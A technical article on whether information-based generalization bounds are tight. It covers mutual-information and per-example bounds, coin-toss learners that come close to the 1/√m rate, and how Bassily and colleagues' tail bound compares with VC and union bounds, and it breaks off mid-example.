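# Are information-based generalization bounds tight? The 1/√m rate and the lower-bound constructions

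## Training error, true error and what it means for a bound to be tight

A generalization bound limits the gap between an algorithm's performance on its training data and its performance on new data. The classical bounds, which grew out of work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), depend on how rich a set of rules the algorithm can choose from, while information-based bounds depend on how much the chosen rule reveals about the training data. An algorithm that ignores its data cannot overfit, and one that depends on the data only slightly should overfit only slightly. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) traces the current interest in this idea to Russo and Zou (2016) and Xu and Raginsky (2017).

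Information-based bounds apply to any learner, but they look weak compared with the classical ones, especially when the user wants near-certainty that the true error is close to the training error. A better proof might remove this weakness, or there might be learners that really do behave that badly.

### The learner and its two errors

An example Z is a single observation, such as a photograph with its label, drawn from an unknown distribution. The training sample S = (Z₁, …, Zₘ) consists of m independent draws from that distribution. A learner takes S and returns a hypothesis H. Formally, it is a random map that assigns each possible sample a probability distribution over hypotheses. A deterministic algorithm is the special case that puts all the probability on one hypothesis. H can be almost any kind of object. *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning* (Alabdulmohsin,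 2016) allows classifiers, regression functions, cluster centres and density estimates, and one of its constructions is a learner that returns part of its training data. Nobody would use that learner in practice, but a bound for all learners has to cover it.

A loss function ℓ(Z, H) with values between 0 and 1 scores the hypothesis on an example. For a classifier the usual choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Two averages follow:

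- the training error, L_S(H) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(Zᵢ, H), which anyone holding the sample can compute;
- the true error, L(H) = E ℓ(Z, H), where Z is a fresh example, which nobody can compute without knowing the distribution.

The generalization gap is L_S(H) − L(H). Ordinary overfitting makes it negative, because H has lower error on the training examples than on new ones. Most bounds limit the gap's absolute value.

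The gap is random because the sample is random and the learner may be randomized too, so "the gap is small" can mean two things. A learner generalizes in expectation if the average signed gap, E[L_S(H) − L(H)], is close to zero. It generalizes in probability if P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ δ, where t is the size of gap that counts as large and δ is the allowed failure probability. Hellström and colleagues call the second the single-draw setting and regard it as arguably the most relevant in practice, where someone trains one model on one dataset.

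With losses in [0,1], generalization in probability implies generalization in expectation, because if the gap exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most δ, the average gap is at most t + δ. The converse fails because positive and negative gaps can cancel. A learner whose gap is +½ on half of its runs and −½ on the other half has an average gap of zero but never generalizes. Alabdulmohsin constructs such a learner.

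### Hoeffding's inequality and a thousand coins

Take a hypothesis h that someone wrote down before seeing any data. Its training error is an average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality applies:

P(|L_S(h) − L(h)| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2mt²).

For 1,000 examples and t = 0.1, the right-hand side is about four in a billion. This bound would be enough if learning consisted of checking one hypothesis.

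*Is Learning Feasible?* (Abu-Mostafa, 2012) uses coins to show how choosing a hypothesis from the data can make training error misleading. If you toss a fair coin ten times, the chance of ten heads is about 0.1%. If you toss a thousand fair coins ten times each, the chance that at least one shows ten heads is more than 60%. Each coin represents a hypothesis, heads represents a correct prediction, and each round of tossing all thousand coins is one training example. Every coin has a true error of ½, but a learner that picks the coin with the most heads will, more often than not, have a training error of zero, which is a gap of ½. For m = 10 examples and a gap of t = ½, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability bound of 2exp(−5), or 1.3%. This bound holds for each coin separately but not for the chosen coin, because the same tosses are used both to choose the coin and to estimate its error.

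The standard fix is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all M hypotheses and gives 2M·exp(−2mt²). For a thousand coins and ten tosses this is 13.5, which is useless as a bound on a probability. For thirty tosses it is 0.0006. Because the bound decreases exponentially in m, the required sample size depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm.

The union bound ignores how the learner chooses. A learner that always returns coin number 17 has the same thousand coins available, yet it overfits no more than a hypothesis fixed in advance. To distinguish it from a learner whose choice depends on the data, we need a measure of how much H depends on S.

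### Measures of dependence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. If P is a coin that lands heads three times in four and Q is a fair coin, D(P‖Q) is 0.19 bits (using base-2 logarithms) or 0.13 nats (using natural logarithms). Swapping the coins gives 0.21 bits, so the divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be.

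Total variation distance, by contrast, is a true distance. It equals ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most √(D(P‖Q)/2), with D in nats. For the same two coins, the total variation is 0.25 and the bound is 0.256, so the inequality can be very close.

The mutual information I(S;H) measures the dependence between S and H. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their marginal distributions. Suppose the examples are m fair coin tosses. Then I(S;H) is 0 for a learner that returns a constant, at most 1 bit for one that returns a copy of a single toss, and m bits for one that returns the entire sample. If the examples are real numbers from a continuous distribution, copying even one of them makes the mutual information infinite,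 and any bound that contains it becomes vacuous.

Alabdulmohsin works instead with a per-example quantity, variational information, written J here. Pick one training example Ẑ at random from the sample. J is the total variation distance between the joint law of (Ẑ, H) and the product of their separate laws. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Learning and Information*, computes it for two small learners:

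- A learner that returns the average of m fair coin tosses. If the average is h, a randomly picked toss was heads with probability h instead of ½, a total variation distance of |h − ½|. The mean of that over samples is about 1/√(2πm), or 0.04 for a hundred tosses.
- A learner that returns a copy of one randomly picked example, where each example takes one of K equally likely values. Here J = (1/m)(1 − 1/K), which for a hundred coin tosses is 0.005.

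J directly bounds the expected gap between training error and true error. The average training error is the mean of ℓ(Ẑ, H) under the joint law of Ẑ and H, and the average true error is its mean when the two are independent. The means of a [0,1]-valued function under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between those distributions, so |E[L_S(H) − L(H)]| ≤ J for every loss that depends on the sample only through H. Equality holds for the loss that equals 1 exactly where one distribution assigns more probability than the other, so J is the largest expected gap over all such losses.

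Pinsker's inequality then leads back to mutual information. Because the examples are independent, what H reveals about the whole sample is at least the sum of what it reveals about each example, so a randomly picked example accounts for at most I(S;H)/m. Pinsker's inequality turns this into

|E[L_S(H) − L(H)]| ≤ J ≤ √(I(S;H)/(2m)), with I in nats.

The outer inequality is the standard mutual-information bound. Recent work such as *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) still uses it as the baseline, together with a refinement that treats the examples one at a time. The bound is fairly tight for the thousand coins. The choice of coin reveals at most ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, so with ten tosses the bound is 0.59, while the expected gap has magnitude about 0.46. The bound is looser for the average of a hundred tosses, which reveals about 3 nats and gives a bound of 0.12,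 while J is 0.04.

### VC dimension and differential privacy

The VC dimension of a class of hypotheses is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, for example, label every point from some cut-off upwards 1 and every point below it 0. A threshold can give a single point either label, but it cannot label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so the VC dimension is 1.

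On m distinct points, thresholds produce only m + 1 of the 2ᵐ possible labelings. A finite VC dimension helps for roughly this reason. The class may be infinite, but the number of labelings the union bound has to cover grows only polynomially in m, and the exponential term in Hoeffding's inequality shrinks faster than that number grows. The resulting guarantee holds for all hypotheses in the class at once, however the learner picks among them.

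Differential privacy began as a guarantee for people whose records sit in a database. An algorithm is (ε_DP, δ_DP)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set O of outputs,

P(H ∈ O | S) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P(H ∈ O | S′) + δ_DP.

The guarantee is called "pure" when δ_DP = 0. For example, suppose a program reports one person's yes-or-no answer truthfully with probability ¾ and flips it otherwise. The program is purely private with ε_DP = ln 3, because each possible report is at most three times as likely under one answer as under the other.

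The learner that copies one random example shows what δ_DP permits. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, note that it has δ_DP = 1/m: altering one record changes the output only if the algorithm happens to pick that record. It also publishes somebody's data in full every time it runs, so practitioners normally ask for δ_DP far below 1/m. (δ_DP is a property of the algorithm and has nothing to do with δ, the failure probability in a generalization bound, though the literature often uses the same letter for both.)

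Differential privacy, like J, limits the influence of single examples. When ε_DP = 0, privacy means that changing one example moves the output distribution by at most δ_DP in total variation, so J is also at most δ_DP.

### The question

So far the information bounds concern the average gap. For the probability of a large gap, Alabdulmohsin gives

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| ≥ t) ≤ (5/(2t)) · [J + √(log 9/(25m))].

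The right-hand side is linear in J, which is typically of order 1/√m, as with the average of coin tosses. VC theory instead gives a probability that decays exponentially in m. For the average of 10,000 tosses and t = 0.1, the formula gives 0.17, while Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed hypothesis gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷. According to Section 5.6 of the paper, the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because for every rational t between 0 and 1 there is a learner whose gap has size t with probability exactly J/t. The 2020 version makes the same claim, with 7/2 in place of 5/2.

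*Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2022) proves that information about single examples controls the expected gap but cannot control the squared gap or the gap in a single draw. Read literally, this contradicts the inequality above, which seems to need an extra condition. The question of tightness does not depend on that inequality, though, because *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) uses information about the whole sample to bound the same probability by (I(S;H) + 1)/(2mt² − 1), with I in bits. This bound is also linear in the information and far from exponential in m.

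"Tight" here means that at least one combination of learner, distribution and loss, however odd, attains the bound up to a constant factor. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) uses a much stricter definition, under which a bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution. The paper shows that no bound computed only from the sample and the hypothesis can be uniformly tight when the sample size m is at most half the VC dimension. A bound can easily be tight in the weaker sense and still be very loose for the learner of interest.

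Even in the weaker sense, a bound has several parts, and an example that attains it in one need not attain it in the others. Bassily and colleagues accordingly use one construction for the dependence on I and t and a different one for δ. Asking whether the bounds can be improved therefore means asking about several things:

- The rate in m. The expected gap is at most √(I/(2m)). Does any learner with a fixed amount of information really have a gap of order 1/√m, or would a better proof give 1/m?
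- The failure probability. If the bound on a large gap is proportional to 1/m, cutting δ from 10% to 0.1% takes a hundred times as many examples. Under a VC bound, where m grows with log(1/δ), the part of the sample size that depends on δ only triples.
- The information term. With t fixed, must the probability of a large gap grow in direct proportion to J, or to I?
- The size of that term for learners worth using. A bound could be unimprovable in every respect above and still say nothing, if accurate learners cannot help revealing a great deal.

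The last of these may matter most in practice, though it does not concern the inequality. Bassily and colleagues show that any learner that always returns a threshold with zero training error must, on some distribution, reveal an amount of information that grows without limit, though very slowly, as the domain grows. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) studies a variant of this information measure that counts only what the output reveals about which member of each of m pairs of candidate examples was used for training. It describes a family of distributions on which even bounds that divide the information by m, with no square root, do not always vanish, but it does not rule out bounds that rest on other assumptions.

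## One bit chosen from the data: why the expected gap falls as 1/√m

A learner's expected gap is at most √(I(S;H)/(2m)), with I in nats. To show that the 1/√m rate cannot be improved to 1/m, it is enough to find one learner whose gap falls as 1/√m while I(S;H) stays fixed. One such learner sees m coin tosses and predicts the side that came up more often. The proof comes first because it also shows which learners can come close to the bound.

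### The bound from the Donsker–Varadhan formula

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives the original result, for data analysis in general. Suppose an analyst computes many estimates from a dataset and reports the most interesting one. If the choice depends on the noise in the estimates, the reported value is biased. The paper bounds this bias by the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) applies the argument to learners. The choice becomes the hypothesis, the estimates become the training errors, and the number of candidates may be infinite.

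Both proofs start from Donsker and Varadhan's formula for the KL divergence between two distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = sup_F { E_P[F] − log E_Q[e^F] }.

The supremum is over all functions F for which the right-hand side is well defined, so any particular F gives a lower bound on the divergence. If F is much larger on average under P than under Q, and is rarely large under Q, then the divergence must be large.

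Let P be the joint law of (S, H). Let Q be the law under which S and H have the same separate distributions but are independent. Then D(P‖Q) is I(S;H). Write g for the gap L_S(H) − L(H) and G for its average under P, which is the expected gap of the real learner. Choosing F = λg, for any real number λ, gives

I(S;H) ≥ λG − log E_Q[e^(λg)].

The last term involves only a hypothesis that has nothing to do with the sample, so ordinary probability theory can handle it. A random variable U is σ-sub-Gaussian if log E[e^(λ(U − EU))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the loss of each fixed hypothesis is σ-sub-Gaussian. An average of m independent losses is then σ/√m-sub-Gaussian, and

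I(S;H) ≥ λG − λ²σ²/(2m).

The right-hand side is largest at λ = mG/σ², where it equals mG²/(2σ²). Solving for G gives the bound:

|G| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;H)/m).

A loss between 0 and 1 is ½-sub-Gaussian whatever its distribution, which turns this into √(I(S;H)/(2m)).

Subtracting the true error in g avoids a false assumption in Xu and Raginsky's proof. They put the training error L_S(H) into the formula on its own, and assume that if it is sub-Gaussian for every fixed hypothesis, it is sub-Gaussian with the same parameter for a random one. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) repeats a counterexample. If the loss is h + z and z is standard Gaussian, the loss is 1-sub-Gaussian for each fixed h, but if h itself follows a Cauchy distribution, the loss does not even have a finite mean. The assumption can also fail for bounded losses. Suppose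 one hypothesis always has loss 0, another always has loss 1, and H is chosen between them by a fair coin toss. Then the training error is 0 or 1 with equal probability, however many examples there are. Subtracting L(H) makes the gap zero for both hypotheses, and the theorem holds as Xu and Raginsky state it.

Xu and Raginsky's version is looser than Russo and Zou's because I(S;H) counts everything the output reveals about the sample, including information unrelated to the errors. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who measures many biomarkers, picks the one with the largest variance and reports its mean. That choice may depend heavily on the data, but sample means and sample variances of Gaussian data are independent, so it carries no information about the sample means and causes no bias. Xu and Raginsky accept the looser quantity because it is much easier to calculate.

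Even a bound based only on information about the estimates can overstate the bias. In another of Russo and Zou's examples, the analyst uses the value of one estimate to decide which of the others to report. If there are k others, all independent of the first and equally likely to be picked, the choice carries ln k nats of information about the estimates, but the bias is zero. So the bound is not close for every learner, and the remaining question is whether it is close for any.

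### The same bound, one example at a time

The per-example quantity J leads to the same place by a different route, and shows more precisely where a bound can lose ground. The full chain is

|G| ≤ J ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ √(I(Zᵢ;H)/2) ≤ √(I(S;H)/(2m)).

The first inequality is the total variation bound of the previous section, which comes from Alabdulmohsin's *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization*.

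The joint law of H and a randomly picked training example is the average of the joint laws of (Z₁, H), …, (Zₘ, H). So J is at most the average of the m total variation distances, one for each Zᵢ, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the i-th distance by √(I(Zᵢ;H)/2).

The last inequality uses the chain rule, which splits I(S;H) into a sum of terms I(Zᵢ; H | Z₁, …, Zᵢ₋₁). Because Zᵢ is independent of the earlier examples, each term equals the information that H and the earlier examples together carry about Zᵢ. This is at least I(Zᵢ;H), the information that H carries alone, so the sum of the I(Zᵢ;H) is at most I(S;H). Because the square root is concave, the average of √I(Zᵢ;H) over the m examples is then at most √(I(S;H)/m).

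Bu and colleagues introduced the middle expression in the chain. Bounds can also use information about random groups of examples, but Harutyunyan and colleagues note that single examples give the tightest of these bounds for the expected gap.

If a learner chooses from only k hypotheses, its output contains at most ln k nats of information about the sample, so its J is at most √(ln k/(2m)). For any fixed finite class, J is therefore at most of order 1/√m. Alabdulmohsin also calls this the typical order of J, but that is only a rule of thumb, since a learner that ignores its data has J = 0. The rule usually holds because most learners respond to averages over the sample, and an average of m independent numbers fluctuates by order 1/√m.

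### Two hypotheses and a coin

Let each example z be a fair coin toss, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. One hypothesis has loss z and the other has loss 1 − z, so each has a true error of ½. The learner picks whichever has the lower training error. If p̂ is the fraction of heads in the training data, the chosen hypothesis's training error is the smaller of p̂ and 1 − p̂, and its gap is −|p̂ − ½|.

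Three tosses are few enough to work through by hand. A quarter of the time all three tosses agree, and the gap has size ½. Otherwise they split two to one, and the gap has size 1/6. The average is ¼. For any odd m the average size is

C(m−1, (m−1)/2) / 2ᵐ ≈ 1/√(2πm) ≈ 0.40/√m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

When the number of tosses m is odd, there are no ties, so the sample determines which hypothesis is chosen. Each is chosen half the time, so I(S;H) is exactly one bit, or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, for any odd m. The bound is therefore √(ln 2/(2m)) ≈ 0.59/√m. The true gap is about 68% of that for large m, so no bound that depends only on I(S;H) and m can replace 1/√m with a faster rate.

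J equals the size of the gap here, so no other loss function would make this learner overfit more. Given the learner's choice, a randomly picked training toss matches the majority with probability ½ plus the average of |p̂ − ½|, so its total variation distance from a fair coin is that average.

Alabdulmohsin calculated that the learner that returns the whole average p̂ also has J ≈ 1/√(2πm). He gives the majority label as an example of processing that improves the guarantee, reasoning that it contains less information than the average. But for an odd number of fair tosses, the majority label doesn't improve the guarantee, because both learners have the same J. At m = 101, for example, their values of J are identical even though the average reveals about 4.4 bits and the majority label reveals one.

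The learner uses its one bit to choose the sign of the gap. The training error of either fixed hypothesis also differs from ½ by |p̂ − ½|, but it is too high as often as too low, so the average gap is zero. By choosing after the tosses, the learner always gets the hypothesis whose training error is too low, though the size of the gap on any given sample is the same. The same bit appears as the ln 2 in Xu and Raginsky's bound on the average absolute gap, which is √((I(S;H) + ln 2)/(2m)) for losses in [0,1]. In their proof, the ln 2 accounts for revealing the sign of the gap. Some such term is necessary because a fixed hypothesis has I(S;H) = 0 but still has an average absolute gap of 0.40/√m.

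One bit can also produce a much smaller gap. A learner that looks only at the first toss, and chooses whichever of the same two hypotheses predicts it correctly, also reveals exactly one bit. Only that toss lowers its expected training error below ½, so its expected gap has size 1/(2m).

| Tosses | Learner | Size of expected gap | Per-example information bound | Whole-sample information bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
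| 101 | majority | 0.0398 | 0.0398 | 0.0586 |
| 101 | first toss | 0.0050 | 0.0058 | 0.0586 |
| 10,001 | majority | 0.00399 | 0.00399 | 0.00589 |
| 10,001 | first toss | 0.00005 | 0.00006 | 0.00589 |

With about a hundred times as many tosses, the majority learner's gap shrinks by a factor of ten and the first-toss learner's by a factor of a hundred. The whole-sample bound is the same for both because each learner takes one bit in total from the sample, and the bound doesn't depend on how that bit is spread across the tosses. It must therefore hold in the worst case, where the bit carries a little information about every toss.

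### Where the missing third goes

For the majority learner, the first three quantities in the chain agree to three significant figures at both sample sizes. The whole difference between 0.40 and 0.59 comes from the last step, where I(S;H) replaces the per-example informations. Each toss shares about 1/(πm) nats with the choice, so the m tosses together account for 1/π ≈ 0.32 nats, or 0.46 bits. The rest of the bit is information about combinations of tosses, which raises I(S;H) but adds nothing to the expected gap.

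The bound is tighter for a learner that chooses less decisively. Equality in the Donsker–Varadhan formula requires F to be the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, up to a constant. Since the proof uses F = λg, the bound is nearly exact for learners that choose each hypothesis with a probability that depends exponentially on its training error. The Gibbs algorithm, which Xu and Raginsky derive to trade training error against information, has this form. With no prior preference among the hypotheses, it picks h with probability proportional to e^(−βL_S(h)), where a larger β means a stronger preference for low training error.

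For the two coin hypotheses with β = √m and large m, the learner reveals about 0.094 nats. Its expected gap has size 0.207/√m and the bound is 0.216/√m, so the gap is now 95% of the bound. The ratio of gap to bound approaches 1 as β gets smaller relative to √m. So for losses in [0,1], even the factor of ½ under the square root is the best possible.

### The best of k hypotheses

In the coin example, the information is at most one bit. To see whether the gap can also grow as √I, let each example be a row of k independent fair tosses, and let the j-th hypothesis have the j-th toss as its loss. This is the previous section's thousand-coin example with k coins instead. The learner again picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error.

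When m is large, each training error is roughly Gaussian with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√m). The expected maximum of k independent standard Gaussians grows like √(2 ln k), and the expected minimum is its mirror image. So the gap has size about

√(2 ln k) · 1/(2√m) = √(ln k/(2m)),

which is exactly the bound for a learner that reveals ln k nats.

The expected gap approaches the bound slowly as the number of hypotheses k grows. It is 48% of the bound for k = 2, 72% for k = 10, 87% for k = 1,000 and 92% for k = 1,000,000. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the gap is about 0.0162 and the bound 0.0186. Two independent hypotheses give a smaller expected gap than the mirrored pair z and 1 − z (0.28/√m against 0.40/√m), because both of their training errors can be too high at once, while in the mirrored pair one is always too low.

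Russo and Zou state this tightness for Gaussian estimates, in a setting without training examples. If an analyst reports the largest of k independent estimates, each Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the choice has ln k nats of information, and the bias approaches the bound σ√(2 ln k) as k increases. The sample size enters only through σ, which is proportional to 1/√m when each estimate is an average of m observations. Extending the result to losses in [0,1] relies on the central limit theorem, so m has to be large compared with ln k. With a thousand coins and ten tosses, the bound was 0.59, but the gap cannot exceed ½ when the true error is ½.

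Russo and Zou also consider an analyst who reports one of the k₀ largest estimates, chosen at random. This choice reveals ln(k/k₀) nats, and the bias again approaches the bound, now σ√(2 ln(k/k₀)), as k/k₀ increases. To prove this, they split the estimates into k₀ groups of equal size and take the largest in each. The average of these group maxima cannot exceed the average of the k₀ largest estimates overall, and each group maximum is close to the bound.

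For Gaussian estimates with unit variance and arbitrary means, they also show that the squared error of the reported value is at least I/8 − 2.5 and at most 10I + 1.5, where I is the information in the choice of the largest estimate. The squared error therefore grows in proportion to I across this whole family of problems. The constants are weak, however. The lower bound is positive only when I exceeds 20 nats, which requires almost half a billion estimates that are equally likely to be the largest.

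In all the cases that come close to the bound on the expected gap, the candidates are equally good. Russo and Zou simulated the case where one is better. They drew 1,000 Gaussian estimates with unit variance, one with a mean between 1 and 4 and the rest with a mean of zero, and averaged over 1,000 runs. As the favoured estimate's mean rose, the analyst picked it more consistently, and both the information and the bias fell.

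The same happens in the coin example if the coin lands heads 60% of the time and m is 101. The learner picks the worse hypothesis on only 2% of samples, and its choice reveals about 0.1 nats about the sample. The expected gap is 0.005, down from 0.040 with a fair coin, and the bound is 0.022, down from 0.059. As m grows further, the gap falls exponentially, because the learner almost always picks the same hypothesis. The 1/√m rate is therefore a worst case over distributions, and the gap is much smaller when one hypothesis is clearly better.

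None of these learners is likely to have a gap much larger than its average. In the fair-coin example the gap has size |p̂ − ½| whichever hypothesis wins, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed hypothesis applies to the learner. With 10,001 tosses, a gap of 0.02, five times the average, has probability below 0.0007. For the best of k hypotheses, the union bound multiplies this kind of bound by k, and it still decays exponentially in m. These examples therefore settle the rate in m for the expected gap but not the dependence on δ. They overfit slightly on almost every sample, whereas a learner whose probability of a large gap falls only as 1/m would have to overfit badly on rare samples.

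## Bounds on the probability of a large gap, and the contrast with VC theory

A bound on the expected gap allows a learner to do well on 99 samples out of 100 and badly on the hundredth. To rule this out, we need a bound on the probability that the gap is larger than t. VC bounds on this probability fall exponentially in m, but bounds that use only mutual information fall as 1/m or 1/√m, and their proofs show why the exponential decay is lost.

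### Comparing the learner with one that ignores its data

Bassily and colleagues prove, as Theorem 8 of their paper, that

P(|L_S(H) − L(H)| > t) < (I(S;H) + 1)/(2mt² − 1), with I in bits,

whenever the denominator is positive. For a learner that reveals ten bits and a gap of t = 0.1, the right-hand side drops below one at 600 examples. It is 5.5% at 10,000 examples and 0.55% at 100,000.

The proof starts with a hypothetical learner whose output has the same distribution as H but is independent of the sample. For that learner, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each hypothesis, so the probability of a large gap is at most 2exp(−2mt²). The rest of the proof bounds how much dependence on the sample can raise this probability.

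Lemma 9 of the paper answers this for any two distributions μ and ν and any event E:

μ(E) ≤ (D(μ‖ν) + 1)/log₂(1/ν(E)), with D in bits.

To prove it, write p for μ(E) and q for ν(E). Merging all the outcomes inside E into one, and all those outside it into another, can only lower the KL divergence. So D(μ‖ν) is at least the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q:

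D(μ‖ν) ≥ p log₂(1/q) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − q)) − h(p).

Here h(p) is the entropy of the p-coin, the average number of bits needed to record one toss. Since h(p) is at most 1 and the term before it is never negative, D(μ‖ν) ≥ p log₂(1/q) − 1, which rearranges to the lemma. The "+1" in Theorem 8 comes from the bound h(p) ≤ 1.

Because ν(E) enters only through its logarithm, a small divergence can make a rare event fairly common. If E has probability one in a million under ν, a single bit of divergence can raise its probability under μ to 6.8%, and the lemma's upper limit is 10%. The paper has an example where the lemma is almost exact. Let μ be uniform on 2,048 outcomes and let E contain half of them. Let ν give E a total probability of 1/1,024 and be uniform inside E and uniform outside it. The divergence is just over 4 bits, so the lemma gives an upper limit just over ½, and μ(E) is ½.

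Lemma 10 applies this to a learner, one hypothesis at a time. For a hypothesis h, let E_h be the set of samples on which h has a large gap. Take ν to be the ordinary law of the sample, and μ to be the law of the sample given that the learner returned h. If every E_h has probability at most α under ν, Lemma 9 gives

P(S ∈ E_h | H = h) ≤ (D(μ‖ν) + 1)/log₂(1/α).

We now average over the hypotheses that the learner returns. The divergences average to I(S;H), by the definition of mutual information, and the left-hand side becomes the probability of a large gap. With α = 2exp(−2mt²), the denominator is 2mt²·log₂e − 1, or about 2.89mt² − 1. Theorem 8 rounds the 2.89 down to 2.

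So the exponential is still there in the proof, but only inside a logarithm, which turns exp(−2mt²) into a factor of order 1/(mt²).

The lemma is loose when the learner's output reveals very little about its data. A learner that ignores its data has I = 0, and for 1,000 examples and t = 0.1 Theorem 8 still allows a large gap with probability 1/19, or about 5%, where Hoeffding's inequality gives about four in a billion. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, avoid this by solving the original coin inequality numerically for p. With D = 0 this gives p = q, which recovers Hoeffding's inequality. They also show that no better inequality is possible from D and q alone, since two biased coins always attain it.

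For a fixed positive I and large m, this sharper form gives a probability of about I/(2.89mt²), where I is in bits, so the bound still decays as 1/m rather than exponentially.

The logarithmic form is still much better than some alternatives. Issa and colleagues compare it with the inequality μ(E) ≤ ν(E) + √(D/2), with D in nats, which follows from applying the previous section's sub-Gaussian argument directly to the event E. For a learner that reveals one bit, the square-root term is 0.59 however many examples there are.

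### How many examples VC theory and the information bound require

To guarantee a failure probability of at most δ, Theorem 8 requires

m ≥ ((I + 1)/δ + 1)/(2t²),

which is of order I/(t²δ). For a class of VC dimension d, the corresponding number in VC theory is of order (d + log(1/δ))/t². Bassily and colleagues quote this as the sharp result for the case where no hypothesis in the class has to be perfect.

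For a fixed δ, say 10%, the two bounds have the same form, with I in place of d. Take the class of all 2ᵈ labelings of d points. Its VC dimension is d, and a learner that chooses from it reveals at most d bits, since d bits are enough to write down its choice. By VC theory, learning this class takes at least on the order of d/t² examples. If a bound on the gap in terms of I and t required fewer, a learner that minimizes training error could learn the class with fewer examples than this minimum. So at a fixed δ, nobody can improve the factor I/t² by more than a constant.

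The dependence on δ is where the two differ. Let d = 10, so that the class has 1,024 hypotheses and I is at most ten bits, and let t = 0.1. Because the class is finite, the union bound can stand in for VC theory. (General VC bounds have the same shape but larger constants.) It gives a failure probability of 2,048·exp(−0.02m). The number of examples that each bound requires is:

| Failure probability δ | Union bound | Theorem 8 with I = 10 bits |
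|---|---|---|
| 10% | 497 | 5,550 |
| 1% | 612 | 55,050 |
| 0.1% | 727 | 550,050 |

Each time δ shrinks by a factor of ten, the union bound requires another 115 examples, while Theorem 8 requires ten times as many as before. With 612 examples, the union bound guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%, while Theorem 8 gives a bound of 98%. With 55,050 examples, the union bound gives about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵.

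Better constants do not help much. Keeping the factor of 2.89 in the denominator reduces the 55,050 examples needed for δ = 1% to about 38,000. The inequality of Issa and colleagues, the best available from D and q alone, reduces this to about 35,000, still more than fifty times as many as the union bound requires.

Both bounds are correct, so Theorem 8 is very loose for this learner. The union bound also uses the fact that the learner only returns hypotheses from a list of 1,024. Theorem 8 has to cover every learner that reveals ten bits, including those with no such list.

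A learner that always reaches zero training error gets a better dependence on t, but not on δ. A hypothesis whose true error is at least t makes no mistakes on m examples with probability at most (1 − t)ᵐ ≤ e^(−mt). Using this in place of Hoeffding's inequality, Bassily and colleagues replace t² by t in the denominator, up to constants. For the same class, with t = 0.1 and δ = 1%, Lemma 10 then requires about 7,600 examples and the union bound requires 116. Both numbers are much smaller than before, but their ratio is about the same.

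The information bound has a poor dependence on δ, but it can apply when the class has infinite VC dimension, where a VC bound fails however little the learner's choice depends on the data. For example, when the Gibbs algorithm with a small β chooses from such a class, its output can contain only a fraction of a bit of information about the sample, because the sample hardly changes the probabilities of its choices.

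Bassily and colleagues also present their theorem as an extension of the Occam's razor bound of Blumer and colleagues (1987), which applies to learners that always return a hypothesis with a short description in some code fixed in advance. There are few short descriptions, so the union bound applies, and the number of examples needed grows only with log(1/δ). Theorem 8 replaces the description length, which has to be small for every output, with the mutual information, which is an average. This relaxation makes the dependence on δ much worse.

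### Why an average costs a factor of 1/δ

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average a has probability at most δ of being at least a/δ. The average alone cannot give a better bound, because the quantity could be a/δ with probability δ and zero otherwise.

Bassily and colleagues use it in a short proof of their bound for deterministic learners. Let P(h) be the probability that the learner returns hypothesis h. When the sample determines the output, the mutual information I equals the entropy of H, which is the average of log₂(1/P(h)) over the hypotheses that the learner returns. By Markov's inequality, this logarithm is at most I/δ except with probability δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the learner returns a hypothesis with P(h) ≥ 2^(−I/δ). Probabilities add up to one, so there are at most 2^(I/δ) such hypotheses, and the union bound over them requires on the order of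 I/(t²δ) examples.

With I = 10 bits and δ = 1%, this list can contain 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, compared with 2¹⁰ for the learner in the table. A union bound over the list requires about 35,000 examples for t = 0.1. The total failure probability is then 2%, because the learner may also return a hypothesis that is not on the list.

For example, consider two deterministic learners that each reveal about ten bits:

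- One returns each of 1,024 hypotheses equally often. The quantity log₂(1/P(h)) is ten bits on every run, and the table's union bound applies.
- The other returns a fixed hypothesis on 99% of samples. On the remaining 1% it returns one of 2⁹⁹² others, all equally likely. The entropy is 0.01 × 992 bits, plus 0.08 bits for whether the sample was one of the rare ones, which comes to ten bits again.

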